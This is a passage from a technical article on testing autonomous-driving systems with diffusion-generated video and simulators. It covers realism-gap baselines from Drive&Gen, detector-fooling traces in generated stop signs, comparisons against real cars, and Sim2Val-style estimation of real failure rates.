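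To check whether OmniDreams ranks driving policies correctly, NVIDIA ran four policies through 501 scenes for 20 seconds each. It then repeated the runs with NuRec, a simulator that reconstructs recorded streets from camera data, and kept everything else the same. Both simulators ranked the policies in the same order.

Four policies can be ranked in 24 ways, so a random order would match about 4 percent of the time. But three of the four were the same policy with four, two and one cameras, and a simulator doesn't have to be very accurate to show that driving is harder with fewer cameras. The fourth policy, which performed best, was built from OmniDreams. That could have given it an advantage in OmniDreams, although it also came first in NuRec.

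NVIDIA uses NuRec as a substitute for the real recording, so the comparison shows that two simulators agree, not that either matches results on the road. NuRec also keeps the recorded weather, so the comparison doesn't test whether the ranking would hold after a prompt adds snow.

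## Whether a failure on generated images is a real failure

Suppose a planner drives badly in a generated video of a rainy street. The road keeps its original course, every vehicle is in its place, and the video passes the validity checks. Three explanations remain:

- Rain is hard for this planner, so it would drive badly in real rain too.
- The generator has left traces in the images that upset the network, so the planner would drive badly in any video from this generator.
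- The scene combines things that rarely or never occur together, such as heavy rain and sharp midday shadows.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) uses "false alarm" for a simulated failure that doesn't recur in reality, and "false confidence" for the opposite error, when a simulator misses a failure that the real system has. Of the 235 studies it reviews, 76 percent try to reduce the difference between simulation and reality. Only 61 studies report more than one kind of measurement, such as both image quality and driving behaviour, and even those don't necessarily show which differences change a test's verdict.

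### Regenerating a scene without changing it

A tester can measure the effect of generation alone by regenerating a real scene under its original conditions. Any change in the system's behaviour is then due to the realism gap. *Drive&Gen* (Wang, Yang and colleagues at Waymo, 2025) did this for an end-to-end planner. The planner receives nine recent camera frames, the car's past movement and a routing instruction such as "turn left", and outputs a path as a list of coordinates.

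Wang and colleagues' video generator is a diffusion model, but it takes no free text. Its inputs are boxes for other road users, a road map, the car's own movement, the weather and the time of day. The weather input is either rain or no rain. The time of day is given as the sun's direction and height, calculated from the clock time, date and location, because 6 p.m. can be light in June and dark in December. This encoding gave slightly better results than the clock time. They trained the model on about ten million driving segments, each with 17 frames of 128 by 128 pixels.

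For each scene, they sampled ten planned paths from the real video and ten from the generated one. They then ran what they call a behaviour permutation test, which asks whether the two sets of paths differ by more than chance. With real paths τᵢ and generated-video paths τ′ⱼ, the distance between the sets is

T = (1/2M) · Σᵢ minⱼ ‖τᵢ − τ′ⱼ‖ + (1/2N) · Σⱼ minᵢ ‖τᵢ − τ′ⱼ‖

where M and N are the numbers of paths, here both 10. Each path is matched with the nearest path in the other set. The program then shuffles all 20 paths, splits them into two new sets of ten, and recalculates T, 1,000 times. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffled values exceed the original one, the scene fails the test.

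A smaller example shows why this works. Suppose each set has two paths, and each path is a single sideways position in metres. The paths from the real video are at 0 and 0.2, and those from the generated video are at 1.0 and 1.2. The original split gives T = 0.9, while both other ways of dividing the four numbers into pairs give 0.2. The generated video has evidently moved the planner's paths to one side. However, four paths allow only three splits, which is too few to rule out chance, so the real test needs more paths.

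The next table shows results for 5,000 scenes. The path error is the average distance between the planned path and the path the car drove over the next five seconds, presumably in metres. The last column gives the Fréchet Video Distance, a standard measure of video quality for which lower is better.

| Video | Scenes that passed (%) | Path error | Fréchet Video Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | – | 0.755 | – |
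| Generated, same conditions | 69.6 | 0.859 | 39.9 |
| Generated, without boxes | 55.3 | 1.122 | 39.0 |
| Generated, rain | 69.3 | 0.874 | 151.3 |
| Generated, night | 67.7 | 0.876 | 493.4 |

Even perfect videos would fail the test in about 5 percent of scenes by chance. With the original conditions, the videos failed in 30 percent. If the test detected every real difference, that would mean the planner behaved differently in about 27 percent of scenes. The true share is probably higher, because a test with ten paths on each side will miss small differences.

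A pass is weak evidence that a video is faithful. When the generator received no boxes, it put other vehicles in the wrong places, yet 55 percent of scenes still passed. On an empty road, the planner may not need the positions of other cars. The quality score did not reflect the missing boxes, and it was much worse for night videos because most of the real footage shows daytime.

### How much of the error comes from rain

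A tester who compared generated rain with real video would see the path error rise from 0.755 to 0.874, or 16 percent, and might conclude that the planner copes poorly with rain. But regenerating the scenes without any change already raises the error to 0.859. The increase splits into two parts:

0.874 − 0.755 = (0.859 − 0.755) + (0.874 − 0.859)

Before rounding, generation adds 0.105 to the error and rain adds 0.014, which are 88 and 12 percent of the apparent effect. The effect of rain has to be measured against generated video of the same scenes in their original conditions, and by that measure rain raises the error by less than 2 percent.

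Some of the original scenes were already rainy, which makes this baseline slightly too high. Wang and colleagues also generated every scene as dry, which gave an error of 0.858, so changing only the weather code adds 0.016 to the error. They report no margin of error. If the change varied between scenes with a standard deviation of 0.5, its standard error over 5,000 scenes would be 0.007, and 0.016 would be barely distinguishable from zero.

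The planner's error on real rainy drives was 0.854, 0.099 above its average on all real drives. That increase is six times the effect of generated rain. The generator's rain may be too mild, or may lack details such as drops on the lens. But the comparison between real drives doesn't isolate the effect of rain, because the rainy drives may have been on different roads and in different traffic.

Such a comparison can be misleading, as the results for darkness show. On real drives between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m., the planner's error was 0.737, lower than its overall average. Wang and colleagues suggest that lighter traffic can make night driving easier to plan. When they kept the traffic the same and changed only the sun's position, the error was higher at midnight (0.876) than at noon (0.865). The real drives measure the planner's performance on typical nights, but isolating the effect of darkness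 requires the controlled comparison, which does so at least for darkness as the generator draws it.

A planner that sensibly slows down in generated rain scores worse because its path is compared with a reference path from the original weather. Removing the realism gap from the calculation does not correct this.

### What the baseline cannot remove

Subtracting the baseline assumes that generation does equal harm with and without the new condition:

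generated rain − real rain = generated dry − real dry

The generator's errors may not affect the controller equally in all conditions. A generator trained on few images of snow may make more errors on a snowy street than on a dry one, and a comparison of the two would count those errors as an effect of snow. Errors can also hide a real effect. If the generator has already erased the distant lane markings, adding fog cannot make the controller perform worse by hiding them.

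The same approach works for pass-or-fail tests. Suppose a controller fails in 10 of 200 real scenes, in 30 when the scenes are regenerated in their original weather, and in 36 when they are regenerated with rain. The rain versions produce 26 more failures than the real scenes, but only 6 more than the versions regenerated in the original weather. That difference of 6 could come from 14 scenes that fail only with rain and 8 that fail only without it. To see how many of the 14 could be due to chance, the tester can regenerate the original weather a second time with different noise. If 8 scenes fail only in the second version, about 8 of the 14 rain failures would be expected even without rain.

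*Fail2Drive* (2026) uses the same kind of pairing within a simulator. For each route that contains an unfamiliar situation, the benchmark includes an ordinary route at the same place with the same traffic, so comparing results on the two shows the effect of the unfamiliar situation. Of the 600 failures Baresi and colleagues found, 411 came from the least realistic editing strategy. They could add a similar control by training one more student to redraw the track in its original weather. Failures with that student would show how many of the failures come from redrawing alone.

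### Traces that networks react to

A generator can insert patterns that mean little to people but strongly influence a network. *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* (Sato, Yue and colleagues) tested this with self-contradictory prompts, such as "blue stop sign", "square stop sign" and a stop sign with "hello" on it. The prompts changed the sign's shape, colour, text or surface pattern, or all four. The researchers then ran five object detectors, all trained on ordinary photographs, on the images to look for stop signs.

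| Images from | Nothing changed (%) | Text changed (%) | All four changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 95 | 82 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 74 | 68 | 28 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 98 | 88 | 32 |

The figures are the shares of images in which the detectors found a stop sign, averaged over the five detectors. In a survey with 82 participants, only 7 percent of answers identified a stop sign in DeepFloyd's images with altered text, compared with 88 percent for the detectors. But a red octagon that reads "hello" still has two of a stop sign's main features, and a detector may reasonably give them more weight than the word. The participants were also strict, since they recognised a stop sign in real photographs only 65 percent of the time. The last column is stronger evidence of a real failure, because detectors reported stop signs in about 30 percent of the images from two generators even though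 the prompts had removed every obvious feature.

To find out why, Sato and colleagues trained one classifier normally and another on images processed to remove patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people. If the generators insert such patterns, the second classifier should be harder to fool. When all four features were changed in DALL-E 2's images, the normal classifier still labeled 70 percent of them as stop signs, and the second labeled 34 percent. The figures were 66 and 58 percent for Stable Diffusion 2, and 98 and 92 percent for DeepFloyd. The explanation therefore fits DALL-E 2 best, but that generator's altered signs fooled the detectors least. Sato and colleagues say their experiments don't establish the cause.

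The effect can persist in printed images. When 11 images that had scored highly with the detectors were printed and held up to a Tesla Model 3, the car displayed a stop sign for 8 of them, though less reliably at other distances.

These results mean that traces can hide failures as well as cause them. If the prompt contains the word "pedestrian", the generator may draw a figure with the patterns that a detector uses to recognize pedestrians. The detector could then find the generated pedestrian in fog but miss a real one in similar fog.

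Traces can also make a network's response less stable. *Anomaly Score* (2023) measures how easily small changes to an image alter the features a network computes from it, and finds that these features change more easily for generated images than for real ones. Images from better generators usually scored closer to real photographs. The score was also high for images that people take a long time to recognise, so it may partly reflect visible oddities, not only hidden patterns.

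A generator can produce attractive pictures and still leave a large realism gap. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, discussed above, compares the drivable area a network predicts on 96 real street photographs with the area it predicts on generated counterparts. With an ordinarily trained ControlNet, the overlap averaged 0.38. The highest average, 0.58, came from a generator whose pictures had visibly broken down. Nine of the ten generators had extra training to preserve either the network's output or the image evidence behind it, but none preserved that evidence significantly better than the ordinary ControlNet.

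### Combinations that would not occur

The same-condition baseline doesn't address the third explanation. *Drive&Gen* calculates the sun's position from a real date and place, so the sun is always somewhere it could actually be. But the weather code is independent of the sun, and the boxes stay where they were, so a midnight version of a scene recorded at noon still has noon traffic.

A crowded street at midnight does occur, though rarely, for example after a concert. If the planner fails on a generated image of one, the weakness may well be real, but it will seldom matter. A failure on an image of snow-covered trees casting leafy summer shadows on the road is different, because no camera will record that scene and the network may have reacted to the contradiction. The tester can regenerate the scene with the snow but without the shadows, and see whether the failure persists.

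Keeping the traffic fixed isolates the effect of darkness, but it also makes the set of night scenes less like the nights on which the car will drive. Estimating the effect of a condition therefore requires different scenes from estimating how often the car will fail.

### Comparisons with a real car

Running the same test on a physical vehicle is the most direct way to identify false alarms. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) reports such tests with a small car on indoor tracks. It compares pure simulation with three tests of the real car, which received simulated sensor data in the first, real data with virtual objects added in the second, and unaltered real data in the third. The table gives the number of failed runs.

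| System and track | Simulation | Real car, simulated data | Real car, virtual objects added | Real car, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, difficult obstacles | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, difficult obstacles | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The first row shows a false alarm and the other two show false confidence. The simulator's physics had a 30 percent error in the distance travelled under the same throttle commands. But in the first row, the real car also failed every run when it received simulated images, so the false alarm came from the images rather than the physics. In the modular system, which uses LiDAR, Lambertenghi and colleagues bypassed perception and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions. The system then passed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, so its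 real failures came from perception.

These images came from a game engine rather than a diffusion model, and there were few runs. The results support changing as little of the real image as possible, but they don't show how an edit that turns the whole scene into a desert would compare with a real desert.

The tests on the full-size Passat include both artificial filters and real adverse conditions. Across the camera filters, Lambertenghi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.56 between the steering error on recorded images and the failure rate on the road. But none of the five worst combinations of filter and strength on recorded images was among the five worst on the road. Open-loop testing on recorded images could therefore partly separate harmful filters from harmless ones, but it did not identify the most dangerous.

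They also ran the original network on the car three times in each of several real conditions. The car completed every run in normal conditions, one of three on a wet road, and none with mud on the windscreen, sun glare or raindrops. In the filter test, it had finished its route with simulated drops at full strength, but with real drops it got between 35 and 61 percent of the way. The real runs covered a longer route on different days, so the drops may not explain the whole difference, but a tester who relied on the filter would have been too confident that the car could handle raindrops.

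Unlike inpainting, instruction editing can change the road surface, but nobody has shown that the wet roads it produces affect a steering network the way real ones do.

After further training on filtered images, the Passat's network completed all its runs in these conditions. The filters didn't have to look like real mud or glare to help, so an improvement from retraining on failures doesn't prove that the failures were realistic. The same applies to *Drive&Gen*, where training on a million generated videos before real ones lowered the planner's error on real rainy drives from 0.854 to 0.838, while further training on real video alone lowered it to 0.848. Those generated videos repeated the conditions of the real ones, so the gain also gives little evidence about the quality of rain added to dry scenes.

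For diffusion-generated images, the physical evidence consists mostly of comparisons between averages, such as RoboART's hardware trials and the correlations between segmentation scores on generated and real streets. These comparisons don't show whether an individual failure would recur in the real world.

### From a count of failures to a failure rate

If a controller fails in 60 of 100 generated dust storms, the count estimates how often it fails with that generator, that prompt and that set of scenes. The failure rate on the road is a different quantity:

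failure rate = Σ over conditions c of P(c) · P(failure | c)

P(c) is the share of driving that takes place in condition c. A list of hand-picked prompts contains no information about P(c). The table shows an invented example with the same test results for two regions.

| Condition | Failures in the test (%) | Share of driving, region A (%) | Share of driving, region B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0 | 90 | 85 |
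| Rain | 10 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Dust storm | 60 | 0.1 | 5 |

The plain average over the three prompts is 23 percent. Weighted by the driving in each region, the rate is about 1 percent in region A and 4 percent in region B. Adding "sandstorm" and "blowing dust" to the list would also change the plain average, although the roads would be no more dangerous. Even with the right weights, the figures in the middle column still include the effect of the realism gap.

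To estimate a real rate, a tester needs scenes sampled from the driving that the car will actually do, and some scenes with both a real and a generated result. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show how to combine the two. Let Fᵢ be the result of a real run, for example 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and Gᵢ the simulated result for the same scene. There are n such pairs and k further scenes with only a simulated result G′ⱼ. The estimate is

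(1/n) · Σᵢ (Fᵢ − β · Gᵢ) + (1/k) · Σⱼ β · G′ⱼ

The real runs set the level, and the simulated runs correct for the luck of which scenes the real sample happened to contain. If the simulator reports too many failures everywhere, the excess appears in both sums and cancels. The best value of β is Cov(G, F) / Var(G), multiplied by k / (k + n), and the variance of the estimate is then

(1/n) · (1 − ρ² · k / (k + n)) · Var(F)

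where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results.

For example, suppose a car fails in 4 of 100 real drives. It fails in 10 of the generated versions of those drives, including the versions of the 4 real failures, and in 12 percent of 10,000 other generated drives. Then β is about 0.4, and the estimated failure rate is 0.04 + 0.4 × (0.12 − 0.10) = 0.048, or 4.8 percent. Using the generated drives alone would give 12 percent. The correlation is 0.61, so the estimate is as precise as one from about 159 real drives. This is a useful gain, but the 10,000 generated drives add only as much precision as 59 more real ones would. More generated drives would hardly help, because the remaining uncertainty depends on the correlation.

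Pairing is harder for conditions created by a prompt, because an image of a dry street has no real rainy counterpart. Luo and colleagues allow looser pairs, which match a real run with the average simulated result for its category, such as night driving in a city. A tester could match real rainy drives with generated rain in the same way, although the correlation will probably be lower.

The method helps little with very rare failures. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues note that showing a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres. If the real sample contains no failures, F is 0 every time, so its covariance with G and β are both 0, and the generated drives have no effect on the estimate. A tester can instead estimate a quantity that varies from drive to drive, such as the shortest time to a possible collision, but still has to establish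 how that quantity relates to crashes.
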